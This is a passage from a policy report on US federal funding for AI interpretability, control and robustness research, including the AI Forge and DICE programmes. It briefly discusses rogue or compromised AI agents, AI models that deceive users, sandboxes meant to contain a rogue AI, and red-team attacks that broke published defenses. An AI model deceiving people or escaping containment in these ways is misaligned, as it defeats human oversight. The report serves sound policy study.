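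In June, according to Transformer, the administration also stopped CAISI from releasing its assessments of AI models. Senator Budd wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director about reports of this order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Two months earlier, NIST had asked Congress for money to double the number of published assessments.

CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the ban either had exceptions or did not last. If exceptions covered only foreign models, that would be worrying for AI Forge, because the program is about the reliability of models that American agencies use, and most of those are American.

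### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

AI Forge's website and NIST's own pages use a new name for CAISI. NIST's home page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST also uses "SI", for super intelligence, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November 24 notice requesting comments on a draft guide. A research article on the center's home page still has "AI" in its title.

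The new name probably comes from Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, says NASA is changing its vocabulary because of the order. NIST made a similar change within two months of the order.

The center's duties are nearly the same as those Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include testing systems for national security risks, writing voluntary guidelines and working with the Department of Defense. Interpretability research is not among them, though the center may do "collaborative research" with companies on making systems secure.

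The center's new name is misleading in that the center has no new authority over superintelligent systems or any others. The renaming also came with no appropriation.

### Staff cuts at NSF

NSF lost staff before the Action Plan came out. In February 2025 it dismissed 168 people, about a tenth of its workforce, and reinstated about half of them in March. More employees left later under government-wide programs that encouraged resignations. These totals do not show how many of the departing staff had worked on AI.

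The cuts are less of a problem for AI Forge than for NSF's ordinary grants. NSF's program officers normally organize outside reviews and recommend which proposals to fund, but AI Forge leaves that kind of work to others. A short-staffed NSF can therefore still take part, but it has fewer experts to check whether the council's choices are scientifically sound.

### New money or redirected money?

The evidence suggests that NIST redirected existing money to AI. Funding for its own laboratory programs fell from $857 million in fiscal 2025 to $844 million in fiscal 2026, but the amount for AI within those programs rose by $5 million. NIST's total appropriation rose from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but $663 million of the new total was for projects that members of Congress had picked, many of them outside NIST.

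Staffing followed the same pattern. The account that funds NIST's laboratories lost 225 positions between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, while AI work gained 12 positions.

The administration wants to go further in fiscal 2027. It requested about $115 million less for NIST's laboratories, with a program increase only for AI. Quantum technology would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. If Congress agreed, CAISI's additional money would come from cuts to other research. The House bill would give the laboratories $725 million, almost the same as the request, so CAISI would still be competing with other research for a shrinking budget.

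Spending less on other things may be sensible for a government that thinks AI is urgent. But NIST's figures do not show the increase in total research that the plan seems to promise when it calls for investment.

Nobody outside DARPA can yet tell whether its money for AI Forge was new. The program may have replaced another one, or DARPA may have had money to spare because an old program was ending, as happens every year. The agency's total budget wouldn't settle the question, since a $15 million program is too small to see in it. DARPA's payments to Riverside Research should eventually appear in the public database of federal spending, which would replace the $15 million estimate with an actual figure. Even then, an outsider couldn't tell whether the money was new without knowing what DARPA would have funded instead.

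## What became of the research strategy, the hackathons and other calls for proposals?

AI Forge carries out only the first of the Action Plan's three actions on interpretability, control and robustness. The second was to make these fields priorities in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, and the third was to hold hackathons. Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026, though both needed much less money than a research program. The White House can write a strategy without a vote in Congress, and a university can host a weekend event cheaply.

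### The strategy still dates from 2023

The White House had begun to replace the strategic plan before the Action Plan recommended doing so. It requested comments on April 29, 2025, and stopped accepting them a month later. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) contains 332 responses. Officials also planned to reuse the 10,068 comments submitted on the Action Plan. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires an update at least every three years, which made one due by about May 2026. A new edition would therefore result mainly from earlier decisions, though the Action Plan could lead it to give the three fields higher priority.

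Those fields already had some place in federal research plans. The fourth of nine strategies in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. It calls for research on testing and verifying what systems do, and on protecting them from cyberattacks and weaknesses in their data. This strategy was one of eight carried over from earlier editions, so it predates the Biden administration. The plan discusses it in about two pages.

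The council put explainability alongside fairness and privacy in a different strategy, on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. The Action Plan calls for much the same research to make military systems reliable. This difference in purpose can affect which methods get funded, because a person refused a loan needs an explanation she can dispute, while a commander needs a warning before the system fails.

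In late June 2026, the 2023 edition was still the newest on NITRD's list of publications. The White House does not appear to have released a successor since then, though this is less certain.

### Two budget memos, ten months apart

A White House memo served part of the strategic plan's purpose. Each year the White House budget and science offices tell agencies which research to favor in their next budget requests. On September 23, 2025, two months after the Action Plan, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) listed four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, including "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and "AI adversarial robustness, resilience, and security".

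These are the plan's three fields in nearly the same words, and Kratsios signed both documents. The memo clearly expresses the same policy, though it doesn't cite the plan. Whether the plan led to the memo's choice of subjects is less clear, because Kratsios's office could have chosen them without the plan.

The memo was also weak. McKenzie and Zhang (2025) point out in *FYI science policy briefs* that it would not directly influence federal spending. Vought and Kratsios gave no funding amounts and did not rank the four areas. AI was one of six technologies under the first of five budget priorities. An agency could have followed the memo while spending all its AI money on new model architectures, another of the four areas.

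On July 21, 2026, Kratsios and Vought (2026) set the priorities for fiscal 2028 in the next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, which no longer names AI interpretability or AI robustness. They told agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as a central priority. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

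The format of the 2026 memo may explain some of this apparent demotion. The memo has no list of AI research fields, and it covers computer science through broad subjects such as statistics and cryptography. It also asks agencies to prioritize AI work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own", including pre-competitive research. Officials could use that sentence to defend AI Forge, which DARPA designed as pre-competitive research on problems that companies neglect, or to cut interpretability research, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already fund some.

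Kratsios and Vought also encourage agencies to offer prizes, and to consider promising in advance to buy a capability that meets clearly defined criteria. The Institute for Progress had proposed both for interpretability in March 2025. The Action Plan recommended interpretability research but left out both tools, and Kratsios and Vought, writing a year after the plan, do not recommend interpretability research.

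A more specific AI strategy may still come. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, names AI and autonomy as one of three priority areas for military advantage, along with undersea warfare and space, but leaves budget priorities to the July memo. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, the science office and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed strategies for individual technologies. An AI strategy could bring back interpretability and robustness, but it would be separate from the overdue R&D plan.

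### No sign of the hackathons

None of the five agencies that were to coordinate these university events appears to have announced one by early December 2026, though a small event at one campus could easily have gone unnoticed.

The closest thing to the hackathons the plan called for is the Presidential AI Challenge, which opened for applications in August 2025, a month after the plan. It is a poor match because its purpose is to showcase what students and teachers achieve with AI, whereas the hackathons were supposed to find faults in AI systems. The President had also ordered the challenge in April, so it would have happened without the plan.

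Public contests to break AI systems are also older than the plan. The Biden White House supported one at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, where more than 2,000 people tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. If a university held a similar contest in 2026, the similarity alone wouldn't show that the plan led to it. An announcement that cited the plan or named one of the five agencies as organizer would be much better evidence.

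A hackathon can produce something that a single team of testers can't, an estimate of how many faults nobody has found. Suppose two teams test the same system separately. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all of them:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different faults between them, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

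The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the whole plan. It reports that, by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the status of the remaining 33 from public information. It found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document or something similar.

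Going by that pattern, the strategic plan should have been one of the easiest to finish. The hackathons may have stalled because the drafters gave them to five agencies without putting one in charge, but that can't explain the delay to the strategic plan, which they assigned to the White House science office.

### What Kratsios told Congress

On January 14, 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on the plan with Kratsios as its only witness. In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) wrote that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". His examples included a review of regulations, the Genesis Mission, data centers, AI exports and education. He didn't mention interpretability, robustness, the strategic plan or hackathons.

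The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's background paper for members, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), describes the recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness but reports no action on it, though it does report follow-up on several other recommendations. The only step it lists for the strategic plan is the April 2025 request for comments.

The government was working on interpretability, although these two documents don't mention it. That same month, DARPA brought eight frontier AI companies together for the workshop that shaped AI Forge. The omission is better evidence of priorities than of inaction, because Kratsios could choose what to present as progress and chose other things.

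His answers to questions were more revealing. Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked what the government should do about the risks of AI. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing, Kratsios said NIST and CAISI had a very important role in developing ways to evaluate models, so that people could trust them. He later complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He argued that most industries would use smaller models adapted to a particular job with data the frontier models had never seen, and that NIST should work out how to measure those.

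He has a point, because further training can change how a model behaves, and a good result for the original may not hold for a version that a hospital has adapted. But NIST's budget request for CAISI, which followed that spring, instead put most of the new money into testing, including published evaluations of frontier models.

Kratsios also said that AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed research funding steady. His statement covers all AI research, so it is weak evidence about funding for these three fields.

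The subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, asked whether Congress should write CAISI into law, so that each new administration would not have to start again. Kratsios called the center very important but did not answer directly. AIP reports that Obernolte was planning a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would write the center into law.

### DICE: groups of agents without a leader

Apart from AI Forge, DARPA's closest match to the plan is a program on groups of AI agents. The solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), is dated June 10, 2026, nine days after the agency announced AI Forge, and comes from the same DARPA office. Teams had until August 25 to submit proposals for the three-year program. DARPA expects to make "multiple awards", but the overview gives no amounts. The start date, for planning purposes, is February 1, 2027.

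DARPA wants AI agents that organize themselves. Most groups of agents today depend on an orchestrator, a central program or agent that hands out tasks and collects the results. An enemy who disables or subverts the orchestrator can defeat the whole group. The orchestrator also becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, because one model can track only so much information.

One of its suggestions is to assign tasks by auction. Suppose a commander asks a group to get supplies across a damaged bridge. A survey drone offers to photograph the bridge and passes the rest of the mission on to its neighbors. A planning agent offers to choose a route, and so on until every task is assigned. If the drone crashes, the group auctions the drone's task again and keeps the rest of the plan.

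DARPA wants the groups to grow quickly while using fewer messages, relative to their size, to recover from a failure:

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages in a mission | Messages needed to recover grow in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decentralization | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | *n*² |
| 2. Adversarial robustness | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | *n* log *n* |
| 3. Scaling | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | *n* |

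Here *n* is the number of agents. For 100,000 agents, *n*² is 10 billion and *n* log *n* (base 2) is about 1.7 million. These are growth rates, not exact limits, but they show why a method that works for 500 agents could fail completely for 100,000.

The other half of DICE is about keeping each agent in its role. One method that DARPA describes, activation steering, comes from interpretability research. Researchers run a model on the same question and answer twice, once with a role such as "scout" and once without. They subtract one set of activations from the other to get a role vector, *v*. While the agent works, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h*:

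*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A larger *α* holds the agent more firmly to its role but may also make it less able to think of a new plan. DARPA wants agents that stay in role and can still think of new plans, and it tells teams to measure the tradeoff.

Users normally can't see a closed model's activations, so for these models DARPA suggests controlling what an agent remembers and which tools it may use, or designing incentives that make good behavior the agent's best choice. The incentive approach assumes that the agent reasons well enough to respond.

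In the third phase, an agent has to stay in its role for 10,000 steps while an attacker feeds it misleading information. Assuming the chance of slipping is the same at every step, an agent that slips about once every 95,000 steps on average would have a 90% chance of getting through all 10,000 without slipping.

DARPA also proposes a way to measure how incoherent an agent is:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

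Bias is the error an agent makes consistently, and variance is how much its answers vary. An agent with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 scores 0.75, while one with a squared bias of 3 and a variance of 1 scores 0.25. The second counts as more coherent, although both have the same total error. An agent that pursued the wrong goal with perfect consistency would score zero, the best possible result, so this measure can't detect a disloyal agent on its own. DARPA also plans to measure mission success.

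The planned tests have a similar gap. The evaluators will create "compromised" and "rogue" agents by instructing them to behave that way. This is practical, but such agents may be easier to spot than ones that an enemy has subverted or that have developed their own goals.

DICE covers all three of the plan's fields. It uses interpretability methods to steer agents, tries to keep them under human control, and defends the group against attack. But DARPA's account of the program's goals and background gives technical reasons and doesn't cite the Action Plan. Its examples of groups whose behavior deteriorated without any attacker include Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, after the plan was published.

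### CLARA, and the money for science

Another DARPA program from after July 2025, CLARA, joins machine learning to reasoning that can be checked step by step. For example, a learned model might produce three statements about a vehicle from a picture, and a separate program might apply written rules to them to decide whether the vehicle is a lawful target. Anyone can check that the program applied the rules correctly, but how the model arrived at its statements remains as opaque as before. The conclusion still depends on those statements, and if each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three are right only 91% of the time.

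The new work that officials highlighted at NSF and the Energy Department was mainly about using AI for science. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission. NSF opened a call worth up to $100 million for laboratories that researchers can operate remotely with AI, and the Wilson Center reports that NSF has since announced a $400 million network of these laboratories. Neither effort is a program on interpretability or robustness.

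One NSF award could still help interpretability researchers a great deal. In August 2025, NSF and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. NSF is paying $75 million of that, enough to fund 50 AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap. University teams could examine the models' activations freely and, if the institute also releases the training data, trace a fault to the documents that caused it.

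### Why the dates prove little

Not everything that came after the plan can be credited to it. NSF announced a $75 million project within a few weeks of the plan's release. It could hardly have reviewed the project from scratch in that time, so it must have started much earlier. The House committee's background paper comes close to crediting the plan when it describes the NSF awards as "consistent with" it.

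DARPA would also have launched some programs on reliable AI without the plan. It had been doing so since XAI, and in 2022 it started Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combined learning with formal reasoning as CLARA does. AIQ and SABER were under way before the plan too. One or two new programs in the year after the plan is about what anyone would have expected from that record.

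The Wilson Center's count measures progress on each recommendation, not what caused that progress. The think tank notes that the Energy Department began choosing federal sites for data centers in April 2025, before the plan came out.

A citation is better evidence of the plan's influence than timing, but agencies also cite White House policy to win support for things they already wanted to do. The best evidence would be a feature that the agency had no other reason to adopt, and AI Forge has one. The plan named an unusual combination of three agencies and three research fields, and the program has the same agencies and began with the same fields. DICE has no comparable feature. Its subject overlaps with the plan's, but a DARPA office that had watched AI agents spread during 2025 could have chosen it without reading the plan.

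## Are the size and design of the programme right for the problem?

AI Forge is the Action Plan's clearest effect on interpretability, control and robustness research, so much of what the plan achieves in these fields depends on how well DARPA and NSF designed the programme. There are reasonable arguments against five of their choices: to start with small awards, finish each project within a year, let only US citizens and permanent residents lead projects, work on national security problems, and make the results freely available.

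### Is the program too small?

Five days after the plan came out, before the programme had a name, the free-market American Enterprise Institute published *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025). The article called the proposed partnership of DARPA, CAISI and NSF "a start" that "lacks the urgency and scale this issue demands", and asked for a dedicated national effort. The institute was worried about models that deceive their users, and argued that a government rushing to use AI should be as quick to work on understanding it.

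Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the DARPA programme, but his colleague Jenny Marron warned that the government had cut budgets and staff, so agencies would face tradeoffs that could make the plan hard to carry out.

Nobody knew then what the agencies would spend, and there is still no official total, but the rough estimate of $15 million a year can be compared with other funders' figures. Two of these are for British programs, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI. *Funded projects*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes Safeguarded AI. The government modeled ARIA on DARPA. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has a new allocation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The largest figure is from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*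 by Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that helped pay for NSF's safety program under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

| Funder or program | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | About $15 million a year (estimate) | Ten university projects |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | 60 projects in one round |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) | A whole program lasting several years |
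| UK AISI, October 2026 plan | £120 million ($160 million) | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field |

The Alignment Project is the closest match. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems in line with human intent and under human control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and named 60 winners in February 2026, seven months after the launch. AI Forge had named none by late November, almost six months after its launch.

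The average British grant was about £450,000, or $600,000, which is less than half of AI Forge's first-cycle cap. The British program may also have only one round. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026. At $15 million a year, AI Forge's total funding would exceed the British program's in about two and a half years.

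Such totals depend heavily on what they include. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million from the same funder that year, for technical alignment and oversight projects. Safeguarded AI is also hard to compare because it overlaps with AI Forge's work on assurance but has little to do with explaining a model. It now aims to have fleets of AI agents check critical computer systems with mathematical proofs.

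Most of these figures, including the estimate for AI Forge, also exclude computing. The UK government offered Alignment Project researchers up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon.

Companies publish even less about what they spend. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that AI developers disclose how they divide their computing. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its own research and development computing in one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic spent $250 million a year on this computing, 6% would be $15 million, and it almost certainly spends far more. Anthropic alone therefore probably spends more on computing for safety work than AI Forge will spend on everything, although "safety work" may include routine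 testing that a university would not call research.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports how much extra compute OpenAI uses to monitor AI systems in operation. This figure doesn't measure OpenAI's spending on research into better monitoring methods.

The case for a small program is that it doesn't have to match the companies' spending. DARPA wants AI Forge to complement their work, and if a $1.5 million project shows that a method works, a company can pay to develop it further. Money may not be the scarcest resource either. Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own lack of staff. A large new federal fund might compete for the same few experts.

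That shortage is a weaker objection to AI Forge, because universities employ many capable computer scientists who don't yet work on AI safety. Funding could attract some of them, especially now that NSF's budget is under pressure.

There is also a practical reason to want a somewhat larger program. Ten projects spread over nine challenges leave about one team on each, so if a team fails, DARPA will not know whether the problem was too hard or the approach was wrong. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of solving its problem and the chances are independent. With three teams on a challenge, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

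1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Funding three teams on each of the nine challenges would cost $40.5 million a year at the first-cycle cap, excluding computing costs. That is about 1% of DARPA's budget, so the agency could probably afford it without the national effort that the American Enterprise Institute wanted.

### Is a year long enough?

ARIA's experience is a good argument for short projects. David Dalrymple, who directs Safeguarded AI, had planned to fund a team to develop specialized AI that could use the program's mathematical tools. He called off the funding competition in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. A team with a four-year grant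 for that work might have spent most of it on something no longer needed.

Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, makes a related argument in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It says AI developers have more resources and faster feedback than universities and small nonprofits, so safety research has to speed up to keep pace.

But universities can't hire that quickly. US doctoral programs usually admit students once a year, for a late-summer start. If an AI Forge project began in January, a student recruited for it would arrive with about four months left. A doctorate in computer science typically takes five years or more, so the professor would need other money for most of the student's training. The awards will therefore favor professors who already have a team and can move people between projects.

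By contrast, NSF's core computing program offers up to $1 million for up to four years, according to a listing by Granted AI. An AI Forge team with the maximum award would have six times as much per year as an NSF team with $1 million over four years, but would have to stop after twelve months.

One year is long enough to retest published defenses with stronger attacks, or to see whether an existing interpretability tool helps analysts, but it is probably too short to develop new theory. ARIA asked one group of its researchers for a "dissertation-length definition" of formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe the world and check proofs about it. DARPA's agenda includes sandboxes that are secure by construction, which may need similar work.

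Funders who expect very fast AI progress still make multi-year grants. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, yet the funder recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group. It gives early partly because organizations need time to hire and plan.

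A funder can also deal with rapid change by keeping the right to stop or redirect a project, as Dalrymple did with his competition. Resolution's $160 million grant has a similar safeguard, since $52 million of it depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. AI Forge teams already have to demonstrate their results after twelve months, which would be a natural time to decide on a second year. GovSignals doesn't mention an extension for winners. If there is none, DARPA will find it hard to build the "durable research ecosystem" it wants.

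### Who should be allowed to lead?

DARPA's June notice limits project leadership to US citizens and permanent residents without giving a reason. One plausible reason is that a leader may deal with national security officials and learn of weaknesses that companies have not yet fixed. Another is that a successful project could later become controlled or classified, and a leader without citizenship or permanent residence might be unable to stay on it. DARPA also asked each university whether it could handle such research.

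The limit excludes many people in this field. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, according to the NSF. A 2022 count by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

These figures overstate the effect on AI Forge. MacroPolo counted where people studied, and many of those who studied abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents. Few doctoral students would lead a $1.5 million project even without the rule. It probably matters most for young professors on work visas, because applicants born in India or China can wait many years for permanent residence. These professors can still join a team, so the programme mainly loses project ideas that they can't persuade a colleague to propose.

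The security benefit is also limited because the teams are supposed to publish their work. NSF places no such restriction on the leaders of its ordinary research grants. A narrower rule could cover only projects whose leaders need sensitive information, but officials would have to identify those projects before the research began.

Britain took nearly the opposite approach. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) lists universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world as eligible, subject to due diligence. The 60 winning projects come from eight countries and include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI under control. The programme is also paying two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. Predictability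 was the Action Plan's main concern.

AI Forge's ban on project leaders from outside universities may do more harm than the citizenship rule. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving credits with pioneering AI control in the narrow sense, could advise a university team but could not lead a project on the subject. The ban is a poor way to get the best proposal on each challenge. Reserving the money for universities does make sense if the aim is to bring new people into the field, and Redwood hardly needs an extra $1.5 million.

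### Does a military purpose distort the research?

The military case for this research has helped it win support from people who disagree on many other issues. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger AI safeguards, praised the plan's passage on the research and described the opacity of AI models as a serious national security risk. Its senior policy director, Brandie Nonnecke, saw many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. She was much more critical of the provisions on state AI laws and "ideological bias", which she thought could divide the parties.

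Some alignment researchers welcomed AI Forge for a more practical reason. When they reposted the program manager's letter on the forum LessWrong in June, they called the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research used in government and military systems. A method for controlling AI agents helps little if the organizations with the most dangerous agents never adopt it.

Companies may be easier to recruit as well. DARPA tells them that taking part will strengthen their credibility on national security and let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems. This gives companies a reason to share models and expertise, but it also gives them influence over the standards officials will use to judge their products.

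The main objection is that a programme built around beating an enemy may neglect dangers that both sides share. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS wrote that the plan's focus on a race with China downplays the risk of powerful AI systems that no human controls. They suggested that the two countries might need to agree on common guardrails, such as preserving the reasoning that many models write in ordinary language before they answer, because it makes them easier to supervise. The American Enterprise Institute was also concerned that models trained only for results could develop reasoning that people can't follow.

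AI Forge addresses part of this worry. In its first agenda, DARPA asks for sandboxes that could contain even an AI scientist that goes rogue, and a sandbox that works for the Pentagon should also work for a hospital. But none of the fifteen original challenges was specifically about keeping a model's reasoning readable. That would be a good use of public money, since a company that gave up performance for readability could lose customers.

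O'Brien also argued that industry neglects interactions between AI agents and that the government should study them. DARPA included groups of agents in its first agenda and made them the subject of DICE, but by November AI Forge no longer had a separate challenge for them.

The programme is a worse match for harms that have no military counterpart, such as a chatbot slowly encouraging a lonely teenager's delusions. Interpretability tools could help find the cause, but a programme that measures success on military missions gives researchers little reason to look for it. NSF could fund such work separately, so the military focus does the most damage if AI Forge replaces civilian research instead of adding to it. In that case, scientists who refuse military money on principle would also have fewer places to apply.

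### Should the results be free to everyone?

Open licensing fits the economic case for public research, and ARIA also plans to release its mathematical toolkit as open source. Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will train their models on the toolkit, and that the better models will then make it more useful.

But rivals can use the results too, and China's developers are close behind. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A Chinese laboratory could therefore apply a published AI Forge method to a strong model of its own almost at once.

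Whether that is bad for the United States depends on the method. If Guest and O'Brien are right that uncontrolled AI threatens both countries, Americans are safer when Chinese companies can also detect a model's hidden goals. But a better defense against jamming and deception could make an enemy's drones more dependable in a war. Many methods would have both effects. For example, a tool that reveals why a model misreads a scene would help both a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile designer.

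Keeping such tools secret would be risky too, because outside researchers find mistakes in published methods, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke twelve published defenses. If those defenses had been secret, their developers might still trust them, and a foreign intelligence service might have been the first to discover that they fail.

Publishing attacks requires more caution than publishing defenses. A team that studies adaptive attackers will probably discover new ways to break models that agencies already use, and anyone could copy a working attack as soon as it was published. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. An open license allows this delay because it governs what people may do with software once they have it, not when it is released. AI Forge could adopt the same practice for attacks and publish everything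 else immediately. But 90 days would not be enough for a weakness that a company can remove only by training a new model, and the Pentagon might have to stop using the old model in the meantime.
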